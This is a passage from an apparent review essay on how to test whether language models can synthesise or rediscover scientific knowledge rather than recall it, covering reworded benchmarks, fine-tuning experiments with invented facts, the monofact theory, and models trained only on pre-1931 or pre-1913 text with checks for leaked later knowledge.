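Another approach is to reword the problem in the hope that the model will no longer connect it with the stored answer. Reddy M and Karmakar tried a mild version on 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question, first in different words and then with its key names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% after the first rewrite and 54.5% after the second. Their breakdown by subject puts the starting accuracy at 66.0%, which makes the total fall 11.5 points instead of 7.0, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

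Some of the fall may occur because the reworded question no longer matches what was memorised. But replacing a name with a description also adds the step of working out the name, which would make the question harder even for someone who had never seen it. Rewriting questions from after the training cutoff in the same way would show how much harder.

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and turns research papers into problems. In a conference abstract, Mishra and colleagues describe the aim as recasting landmark discoveries as puzzles "stripped of domain-specific terminology". The full study uses 1,214 machine-learning papers accepted at the 2025 ICLR conference. One language model reads a paper's abstract and writes a short statement of the problem, under instructions not to hint at the solution. A second model, given only that statement, proposes a method in three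 to five sentences. Other models criticise both drafts until they pass, and a further model judges the result.

The three models tested were GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B. The judge accepted 70–79% of the proposals from the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, as feasible and complete, but found that only 14–19% matched the published method. Mishra and colleagues read this gap as evidence of genuine exploration, since a model reciting the papers would have matched them more often.

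The gap has other explanations. The instructions called for a novel and non-obvious method, which would discourage a model from giving a published answer it remembered. A proposal that differs from one paper may also come from another. For example, on a problem about making graph neural networks report their uncertainty accurately, both GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B proposed established statistical techniques. The match rate also depends heavily on what counts as a match. Under a looser standard reported in the first version of the study, 75–84% of the best model's proposals resembled the published method.

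The success rate is uncertain too, because nobody built or tested the proposed methods. In one configuration, changing the judge raised the rate from 74% to 84%. Twenty AI researchers compared the models' proposals with published solutions from the 2026 conference, which the models were much less likely to have seen. The researchers preferred the models' proposals for originality and for solving the problem, but their agreement with one another was only fair. In a separate comparison by Mishra and colleagues themselves, the human abstracts won 17 of 18 times.

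### Whether a model can see through the disguise

The full study disguises its known questions only lightly. One problem asks how to design an associative memory for hierarchical data, given that Euclidean representations distort deep trees. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B both proposed the published solution, hyperbolic space, and Mishra and colleagues call this a clean rediscovery. But the problem statement keeps the field's vocabulary, and its mention of Euclidean distortion hints at hyperbolic space, the best-known alternative for trees. The models may have recalled the paper, recalled the general technique, or followed the hint.

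Their contrasting example contains no such hint. The problem was to make AI agents act faster when each action has to wait for the previous one. The published solution borrowed a technique from processor design. A faster model guesses the next actions, and the system starts on them early and discards the wrong guesses. Both tested models suggested storing earlier results or compiling the steps instead. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that models rarely carry ideas between fields, though a few examples aren't enough to establish how rarely.

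A disguised question needs enough detail to have a definite answer, and that detail may be enough for a model to recognise the original. Suppose a tester avoids the word Raynaud's and asks which food might help people whose blood is unusually thick and whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. A model with ordinary medical knowledge could name the disease and then recall the fish-oil hypothesis. Removing the thick blood or the cold fingers would make the disease harder to recognise, but it would also leave the model with less information to reason from.

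Testers can ask the model to name the field, paper or discoverer behind a puzzle, and discard any puzzle whose source it can name. This misses some cases, because a model may have drawn on a source it cannot name. A better check is to change the problem so that the published answer is wrong, much as Shi and colleagues did with their small mathematical structures. A model that still gives the published answer is probably reciting it.

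Whoever writes the puzzle can also give too much away. Kostoff and colleagues made this objection to Gordon and Lindsay. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) raises it against programs that rediscovered the Sun-centred planetary system and the equations of motion, because their creators may have represented the data in a way that favoured the known answer. AInstein carries a similar risk, since the model that writes each problem has just read the solution.

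### Questions that fail an audit

Discarding every question whose answer appears in the training text also discards any answers the model derived. One way to keep using such questions is unlearning, which tries to remove a chosen piece of knowledge from a trained model.

Discarding flagged questions also changes the difficulty of the test. A masked-word probe flags questions whose wording is easy to predict, and those may be easier for reasons unrelated to memory. If a model then scores lower on the remaining questions, the tester cannot tell how much of the drop comes from removing remembered answers rather than from keeping harder questions. Comparing the model with people, or with an older model trained on text that predates the questions, would help separate the two effects.

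## Training experiments in which no document states the answer

A tester who audits a finished model has to infer what it learned, but an experimenter who trains a model can write training documents that together imply an answer none of them states. If the model then gives that answer, it either combined the documents or guessed. Most experimenters do this by *fine-tuning*, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on a small set of new documents. They usually invent the names in these documents, so the facts cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training.

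### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between familiar cities and a place with a name such as "City 50337". One statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance narrows the location to a circle on the globe, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third usually to one. City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so. For safety reasons, they wanted to know whether a model could recover a dangerous fact from the remaining training data if developers deleted it.

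Treutlein and colleagues hid five cities in this way (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and wrote 5,045 statements about each. The familiar cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that the model could not infer the location from close neighbours. They also added noise to the distances, so that exact matches with a memorised table would not help. Over ten training runs, the models named the right city 56% of the time, with no statements in the prompt and no written reasoning. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which number belonged to which city, would be right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When given a choice of foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned the correct one an average probability of 57%.

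Background knowledge helped the models identify cities. Their distance predictions for faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, most of the way from Paris to London. A model that had placed City 50337 only roughly could still name Paris, because few cities in that region are as famous. That is still synthesis, but the same method would probably do worse with an obscure town.

The other four tasks hid different kinds of fact.

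| Task | What each document showed | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but models could usually tell 0.7 from 0.8 |
| Functions | One input and output of a named rule | The rule, such as $x + 14$ | Wrote out most simple rules, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of an unnamed rule | Which two rules were in use | Poor, but above the baseline |
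| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct values |

The coin task required the most evidence, because it takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave, so the models had combined evidence from many documents. In the function task, to check that the model was not just naming a popular function, they measured how often it gave one function's definition when asked about another, and repeated the task with unusual functions such as $x + 883$.

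The timing of the inference is less clear. Treutlein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and asked the same questions, again without written reasoning. The model essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden values during training, not when they read the question. Treating City 50337 as Paris would reduce a model's errors on thousands of distance questions at once, so training would push the model toward that answer. A finished model that reads two papers is no longer being trained, so it gets no similar push toward connecting them.

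Later experiments extended the result to the model's own behaviour. In one, described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to make risky choices then described themselves as risky. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models use facts stated earlier in their training to explain later examples. Zahavy's objection still applies, because the candidate explanations were already in the training data and he accepts that models can choose among known explanations.

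### Two facts in separate documents

Swanson's hypothesis joined a few specific findings instead of averaging thousands of hints. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the simplest version of such joining. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-step question would then ask where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 chains, the training data included this question and its answer as well as the separate facts, to teach the model the task. They tested the model on the other 243, for which the training data contained only the separate facts.

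All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the separate facts. They also did well on the two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Writing out the reasoning helps because, once the model has written "Hay", it only has to answer a one-step question. Answers reached this way still count as synthesis in the sense used here, since no document connected Russ with Showing. What the models failed to do was join the facts without writing out the intermediate step. That failure matters for safety, because overseers would like to read a model's reasoning before it acts, but it does not show that the models couldn't synthesise.

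Where the facts appeared also mattered. Llama 3 8B scored above chance without writing out its reasoning when both facts had been in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains of facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document lets the model learn a direct association between Russ and Showing. If so, whoever wrote the document had already connected the two facts. Swanson's two literatures resemble the separate documents, where models failed unless they wrote out their reasoning.

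Models that answered without writing out their reasoning did better when one of the two facts was real. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real facts involved, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the two facts correctly.

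Based on these results, Balesni and colleagues warn testers that a model may answer a two-step question about real people because it has read the answer somewhere or seen both facts together. They also warn that a model may fail on invented facts because of the way it learned them.

### Why silent joining fails, and when it works

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Zhiyun Shi, 2026) supports the second half of that warning. Shi studied models that had learned a changed fact through fine-tuning, for example that a woman was now a citizen of Japan. The fine-tuned model could state her new citizenship, but when Shi asked for the head of state of her country, it often named the head of state of her old one.

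A language model processes text through a series of layers. Shi found that the model looks up the head of state from its representation of "her country" in the middle layers, and that fine-tuning leaves this representation close to that of the old country. Fine-tuning mostly makes changes nearer the output, where they affect the words the model produces. When Shi replaced the faulty representation with the model's own representation of Japan, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the representation of an unrelated country gave at most 20%. So the model could look up the head of state, but fine-tuning had left it with the wrong representation of the country.

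Shi then added a training objective that corrects this representation directly. It raised accuracy on 213 two-step questions from 30% to 71%, compared with 54% for facts the model learned in its original training. These failures therefore do not come from an inability to reason, at least for changed facts about things the model already knows. Balesni and colleagues' invented chains are a harder case, because the model has no earlier representation of Hay. The method also requires the experimenter to specify in advance which phrase connects the two facts.

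Other remedies are fragile. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built small models that pass the intermediate entity explicitly from one round of processing to the next. Two of their three designs answered almost all the two-step questions when training scored only the answers. When training scored every word, as it does for ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model still recalled both facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that models could join facts in artificial settings after training included an exercise that maps an entity to itself, but it describes the resulting solution as a form of shortcut.

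Evidence on larger models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The researchers gave each model three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those other people. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. The best models reached about 50%, but most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

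*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning switched off. When the facts were in the prompt, the models answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three facts. When they had to recall the facts, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps, although they had learned every fact. The same models correctly named a point two steps away on an abstract network only 9–40% of the time, although the network was in the prompt. Results differ so much between formats that it is risky to generalise from any one. Still, if a model immediately gives the right answer to a question that connects four published facts, testers can infer that it more likely recalled the answer than joined the facts.

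### Facts seen once and facts never seen

In the experiments above, the researchers had one answer in mind for each question. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) report that a model produces more true statements it has never seen when its training data contain many *monofacts*, facts that occur exactly once in training.

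The connection comes from a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose someone has made 1,000 observations, and 120 facts appear once among them while every other fact appears at least twice. The estimated chance that the next observation will be a fact not yet seen is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\text{number of facts seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}} = \frac{120}{1000} = 12\%$$

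To see why, we can remove one observation and check whether its fact still appears among the other 999. It is missing only if it was one of the 120 facts seen once. If we repeat this for every observation, treating the removed one as the next to arrive, it is new 12% of the time. This 12% estimates the *missing probability mass*, the total probability of all the facts that could still turn up but haven't. It doesn't tell us what the unseen facts are or how many there are.

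Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this estimate to explain why language models make things up. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things occur. If 12% of what comes next is new, a calibrated model has to give about 12% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. They assumed that all such statements are equally likely to be true and that nearly all are false. Under these assumptions, almost all of that 12% goes to falsehoods, and no model could discover anything.

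Uzunoglu and colleagues change this by adding a *frontier*, a small set of unseen statements that the training data make plausible. Each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. Let $\rho$ be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If we ignore errors from calibration and from limited data, the probability that the model produces a discovery lies between

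$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,\hat{\mu} \quad \text{and} \quad \beta\,\hat{\mu}$$

With the 12% above and invented values of $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the range is 0.6% to 3.6%. If one frontier statement in ten is true, the model also produces nine false ones for each discovery.

The ignored terms can be large. With 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the allowance for limited data in the lower bound is 0.17, which is more than the 0.12 it is subtracted from, so the bound guarantees nothing. Uzunoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that no one has a good way to measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The theory therefore mainly predicts that more monofacts should mean more discoveries, rather than how many more.

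### Tests on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this prediction by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model receives a list of chemical elements, some desired properties, and the geometry of a crystal without the names of its atoms, and must give the exact chemical formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version.

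A monofact here is a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurs in only one training example. Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 examples in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained each model on another 4,000 examples with written reasoning by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A model had 16 attempts at each test question, and one exact match counted as a discovery. These are the results for gpt-oss-20b:

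| Monofact rate | Success with the crystal geometry | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

In the genomics task, a model receives a DNA sequence 200 letters long and a desired change in its activity in three types of human cell. It must name the single edit that produces this change. There are 600 possible one-letter substitutions, and the edit can also be an insertion. A sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no stretch of more than 150 letters with any other training example. Both models again succeeded more often as the monofact rate rose, whether they had one attempt or 16.

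The trend is convincing, but it accounts for a modest part of the total score. The materials model succeeded on 21.3% of questions with no monofacts, about three-quarters of its best score. Most of the improvement came in the upper half of the range.

The theory's mechanism also explains the main result poorly. According to the theory, more monofacts help because they lead the model to produce more unseen statements. This happened on held-out materials from the 2024 database, where discoveries and falsehoods both increased. But on the 2025 test, 98–99% of the model's output was unseen at every monofact rate, so the extra discoveries came from choosing better among unseen formulas. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the test materials' different mix of elements, which puts them outside the theory's conditions.

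They also tried to rule out variety as the explanation, since a training set with more monofacts usually covers more combinations of elements. They fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 among 10,000 examples and varied only the monofact rate, from 0% to 40%. Success still rose with the monofact rate. But raising the rate this way also gives some combinations more examples. Every combination has two examples at 0%, while at 40%, 4,000 combinations have one each and the remaining 1,000 have six. These larger groups could have raised success by showing the model how formulas vary when the elements stay the same.

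When the models went through the second set of examples three or five times instead of once, calibration got worse at high monofact rates, and success no longer rose with the monofact rate. This fits the theory's prediction that monofacts help only if the model remains reasonably calibrated.

### Whether the discoveries were new

The genomics answers were already known. Other researchers had measured the edits and published the data in October 2024, and Uzunoglu and colleagues held out a random part of it. Both models had earlier knowledge cutoffs, so a correct answer was probably a rediscovery.

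The materials answers were not new either, since the database already held them. They may not even have been new to the models, because a formula can enter a database long after its discovery. According to the Materials Project's *Database Versions*, the largest additions between the two snapshots came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that used machine learning to predict crystals. One release added 15,483 of these materials, and a later one added apparently about 30,000. (The log prints "30,00", but Ballmer's post on the project's forum, *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, reports a total of 45,608, which fits 30,000.) DeepMind had published GNoME in 2023, before either model's cutoff.

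Other formulas may be older still. The Materials Project withdrew its ytterbium compounds in 2023 because the calculations were faulty, and in February 2025 it added 1,073 recalculated ytterbium materials. Someone comparing the two snapshots could mistake a returning compound for a new one. Uzunoglu and colleagues do not say how many test formulas came from either source.

They do report that, before fine-tuning, both models predicted the test materials less well than the training materials. This is some evidence against memorisation. But the test materials also contained a different mix of elements, which could make them harder to predict even if the models had already seen some of those materials.

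Some questions also revealed much of the answer. One of the published training examples, in the same format as the test, lists boron, cerium and magnesium and shows the positions of eight atoms. Only 21 formulas use all three elements and add up to eight atoms, so 16 different guesses by someone who counted the atoms would include the right one, CeMg₆B, 76% of the time. Another example has five elements and 36 atoms, which allows more than 52,000 formulas, so a correct answer to it is far better evidence of synthesis.

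### How large a step the model has to take

Controlled training gives the cleanest evidence of synthesis when the experimenters invent the facts, because nobody has to search the web for leaks about something like City 50337. The experimenters can also hide another city to check whether one success was luck, but they can't repeat the test this way with a real case such as Raynaud's disease.

But the experimenters also make the search much easier. The question about Russ's spouse gives the model both steps, finding the spouse and then the birthplace. Swanson had no such instruction. He would have had one if someone had asked him which food corrects the blood abnormality found in Raynaud's patients, because that question includes the intermediate topic. In the city experiment, every document was about the distances or directions that the model needed. Treutlein and colleagues note that ordinary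 training text contains much irrelevant material, which could make the inference harder, though its greater variety might help.

The experimenters also start from the answer and write documents that imply it. A model trained on these documents only has to find a conclusion that is certain to be there, while scientists reading a real literature don't know whether there is one to find. An experiment could be more realistic if it included many pairs of facts that seem related but support no conclusion, and asked the model which connections it would pursue.

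## Withholding a discovery humans have already made

To test whether a model can make a real scientific discovery, rather than just work out that City 50337 is Paris, an experimenter can choose a discovery that humans have already made and withhold it from the model. The answer key then exists in advance, and a model that succeeded would have made a rediscovery in the strict sense. The experimenter can either train a new model only on text from before the discovery or use unlearning on a finished model.

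### Hassabis's question and the Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis proposed a 1911 cutoff for testing whether a model could discover general relativity. Einstein had already published the equivalence principle by then, so the model would mainly have to supply what he added by 1915. In those years, he came to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time, learned the mathematics of curved spaces with Grossmann's help, and found the equations that connect curvature with matter.

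A model's starting knowledge depends on the language of its training text as well as the date. The largest historical models were trained almost entirely on English text. Einstein wrote his 1907 and 1911 papers in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published their main account of the mathematics he needed in French. A model trained only on English might lack both. That would make it a better test of Zahavy's claim that models can't reach the principle, but a less fair comparison with Einstein.

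Five researchers proposed a procedure for this, the Einstein Test, in May 2026. The developers first give a testing team the system's design and training method. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles everything people knew before it and nothing later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, and the testers check that it learns from nothing else. Next, the testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time could not solve.

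The system can also request experiments. A second group of experts acts as its research assistant and supplies any result that was available at the time or that the equipment of the time could have produced. If a requested experiment was not feasible, the system can design another, and the experts must have it carried out. The test ends when the system claims success, persists with a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it.

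The proposers warn that the testers' description of the problem could point to facts whose importance became clear only in hindsight. Their own example has this problem. For special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion, they suggest asking the system to explain the behaviour of light or time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks). But time dilation is a consequence of that theory, and nobody measured it until 1938. A system given this question would learn that moving clocks run slow, which few physicists in 1904 would have accepted as a fact that needed explaining.

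The research assistants could give away just as much. In 1911 Einstein predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and his final theory doubled the figure. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, with equipment they already had in 1911. Under the rules of the test, a system could ask for that measurement, which Einstein didn't have when he finished his theory, and learn that the 1911 prediction was half the true value.

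The proposal leaves several decisions to historians and other experts, including the time limit and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. In a prospective version, a system, ideally one that has passed the historical test, receives all current knowledge and must produce a new breakthrough in a chosen field. The proposers expect success on past discoveries to predict success on future ones. It probably would to some extent, though the historical test includes only problems that someone has solved.

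### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained models on text from before a chosen date. The largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Levine and colleagues quote Hassabis's question and suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper. They do not report testing a model on either of these, or on relativity.

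Researchers tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write others. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and a program checked their answers. They did far worse than models trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie, one of the pre-1931 models, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. No source from before 1931 contained this decoder, but the program in the prompt differed from it by only that one character.

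TypewriterLM has a training cutoff closer to Hassabis's date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained this 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. The only collection devoted to scientific papers, from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13%. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test as a possible use, citing a 2025 *TIME* interview with Hassabis, but evaluated the model on general language tasks and knowledge of historical events.

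Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, went further and gave a historical model, GPT-1900, the problems that led to modern physics. The model has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, followed by extra training on physics. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then presented it with evidence of the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), black-body radiation (the light that hot objects give off) and radioactive decay, and the model had to reason through why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain them. Hla used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of answer that earn rewards. This version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

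That score is weak evidence of rediscovery. Explaining why an old theory fails is easier than finding its replacement. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations, and Hla chose three that turned out to matter, the kind of hindsight the Einstein Test's proposers warn about. Hla also took the model from the point in training where its score peaked, so the score partly reflects luck. Rewards can also leak the answer. If the judge knows the modern explanation and rewards answers that resemble it, the model learns something about that explanation from each reward without ever reading it.

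The cutoff is also later than the model's name suggests. Hla built the physics models on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, and its card gives 1905 as the cutoff for the extra physics texts. Planck proposed his energy units in December 1900, and Hla notes on the card for a sister model, *GPT-1905*, that its training covered Planck's early work. A correct explanation of black-body radiation from a model with the 1905 cutoff could therefore be recall. Hla's separate line of models that uses only pre-1900 text at both stages, such as *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, is better suited to this question.

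### How later knowledge gets in

A library's date for a book can be wrong, and an old book can have a modern introduction. Developers therefore search the text for signs of later knowledge. Hla, who publishes as mhla, uses a filter that rejects any document that contains an unmistakably later term, such as "photon" or "spacetime", or that mentions years after 1900 at least five times. It also rejects documents that combine three or more ambiguous terms, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation". A popular account of relativity in plain words, with few dates, could pass all three checks. The check for ambiguous terms might remove nineteenth-century work on heat radiation, which is part of the evidence the model would need.

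Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date periodicals. A catalogue may date a periodical by the year it started, so every later volume appears to be from that year. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, and one of its later volumes exposed the model to the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, was the probable source of an earlier version's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This problem is especially serious for a test of scientific discovery, because scientists publish most of their discoveries in periodicals, such as *Nature*, which began in 1869.

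Knowledge can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate Talkie's answers and trained Talkie to prefer the better ones, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this gives the model modern habits, and a smaller version talked in lists after the process. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building every answer in their conversation data from words in a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Claude wrote many of the questions, and people then checked them for modern knowledge.

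### Measuring leakage by surprise and recall

A tester can check a finished model for leaks by measuring how much it is surprised by events before and after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia timelines. They gave the model a description of each event with its year and calculated

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description and year})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

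where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to exactly that text. The result is in bits per byte, and a byte is roughly one letter. TypewriterLM's average was 1.235 for events up to 1913 and 1.604 for later ones. For a description 100 letters long, the difference comes to 37 bits, so the model finds the later description over 100 billion times less probable. Talkie's average also rose, from 1.138 to 1.605. A modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such rise over the same centuries.

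A model's average surprise at thousands of events can indicate that most later text is missing from its training data, but it can't show that a particular answer is missing. A 1,300-token encyclopedia article on relativity would make up one part in 200 million of Talkie's training text, and it would have no visible effect on the model's average surprise at thousands of unrelated events.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly, describing an event without its date and asking what it was and when it happened. They used the 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could identify and date, and the same model judged the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard required only the extra information.

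| Model | Events before the cutoff (strict / relaxed) | Events after the cutoff (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger conversation set | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (cutoff 1875) | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The right-hand column has to be read alongside the left, because a model that recalls few events of any kind will reveal few leaks. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it could hardly recall events from any period. TypewriterLM recalled only 20.3% of the events from before its cutoff, even under the relaxed standard. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the seven later events it revealed would imply about 35 in its training text, or 3% of those tested. The true number could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears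 in fewer documents than a famous event from before the cutoff, which would make it harder to recall. It could also be lower if some of the seven answers were lucky guesses.

Talkie shows that the test misses real leaks. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and that the released 13-billion-parameter model also retains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The released model still scored 0.0% on later events under the strict standard.

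### A cutoff that slopes

A cutoff also removes some knowledge from before its date. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a Chinese model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books that appeared to have been written before 1840. Liu tested it on a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The history describes events year by year from before the cutoff to long after it, so its authors and style change little at 1840. For each decade, Liu divided the model's surprise by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same passages. This separates a lack of knowledge from passages that are hard to predict.

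The ratio was 0.88 for the 1770s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. Liu describes this as "a ramp, not a step". The rise begins before 1840 because the main sources for this period are court chronicles, which officials compiled after each reign ended. The chronicle of the emperor who reigned from 1820 to 1850 dates from 1856, so a rule that excludes books written after 1840 excludes the main record of the preceding 20 years.

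Liu confirmed this explanation by training two smaller models, one on the pre-1840 books and the other on the same books plus court records and other late works. The additions made up only 2.7% of the text. The two models predicted descriptions of events almost equally well for every decade up to the 1810s, and their results diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

Physicists explain most results in reviews and textbooks years after the first papers. A model with a 1911 cutoff would therefore probably be far better at the physics of the 1880s than at that of 1910, while Einstein knew the latest results and some of the people who had produced them. A later cutoff would include the textbooks, but also more work on the discovery itself.

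In Liu's first attempt, the cutoff failed badly without the usual measurements revealing it. That model's training text was also supposed to end at 1840, and Liu dated many of the books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. The program matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century and included his collected works. The resulting text contained very little from after 1644, apart from scattered material from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

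Only one of Liu's tests exposed the late material. Liu gave the model a list of Qing reign names ending with the one current in 1840. The model ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most likely continuation, while the rebuilt model ranked it 203rd. This probe tested for one piece of later knowledge, and a tester withholding relativity would need similar probes for its names, equations and predictions. Even these could miss something, as the rebuilt text shows. It still includes a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor writing in 1924, and Liu reports that none of the tests would detect the notes.

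### What a small model's failure is worth

If a historical model fails to find relativity, the most likely reason is that the model is weak. Luo and colleagues gave several models the ARC tests, which are multiple-choice questions in school science, mostly with four options.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
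| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM were close to guessing. Some of the gap comes from the questions' modern subjects and wording, so the scores understate what the historical models know. But a model that struggles with school science would not derive general relativity even if language models in general could.

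Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that large language models can make discoveries of this kind. Even if they can, a model of Talkie's size might succeed only once in a thousand attempts. By the earlier Bayesian calculation, one failure would then lower our estimate from 20% to 19.98%. A success would change it far more, provided the tester could rule out a leak.

Errors in the training text make these models weaker than their size suggests. Software has to read old books from scanned pages, and it often misreads them. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on conventional scans gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI systems read the scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of withholding later knowledge.

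Historical models could be made larger, but the supply of old text is fixed and shrinks as the cutoff moves back. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the systems now proving open conjectures. Larger models would also make leakage more serious, because a model that learns more from each document also learns more from a stray document written after the cutoff.

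Levine and colleagues have built a control, a twin of Talkie with the same design and the same amount of training computation but trained on modern web text. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, and removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. A tester could give both models the same physics derivation. If the twin, whose training data covers relativity, also fails, the tester can't conclude anything about discovery from Talkie's failure.

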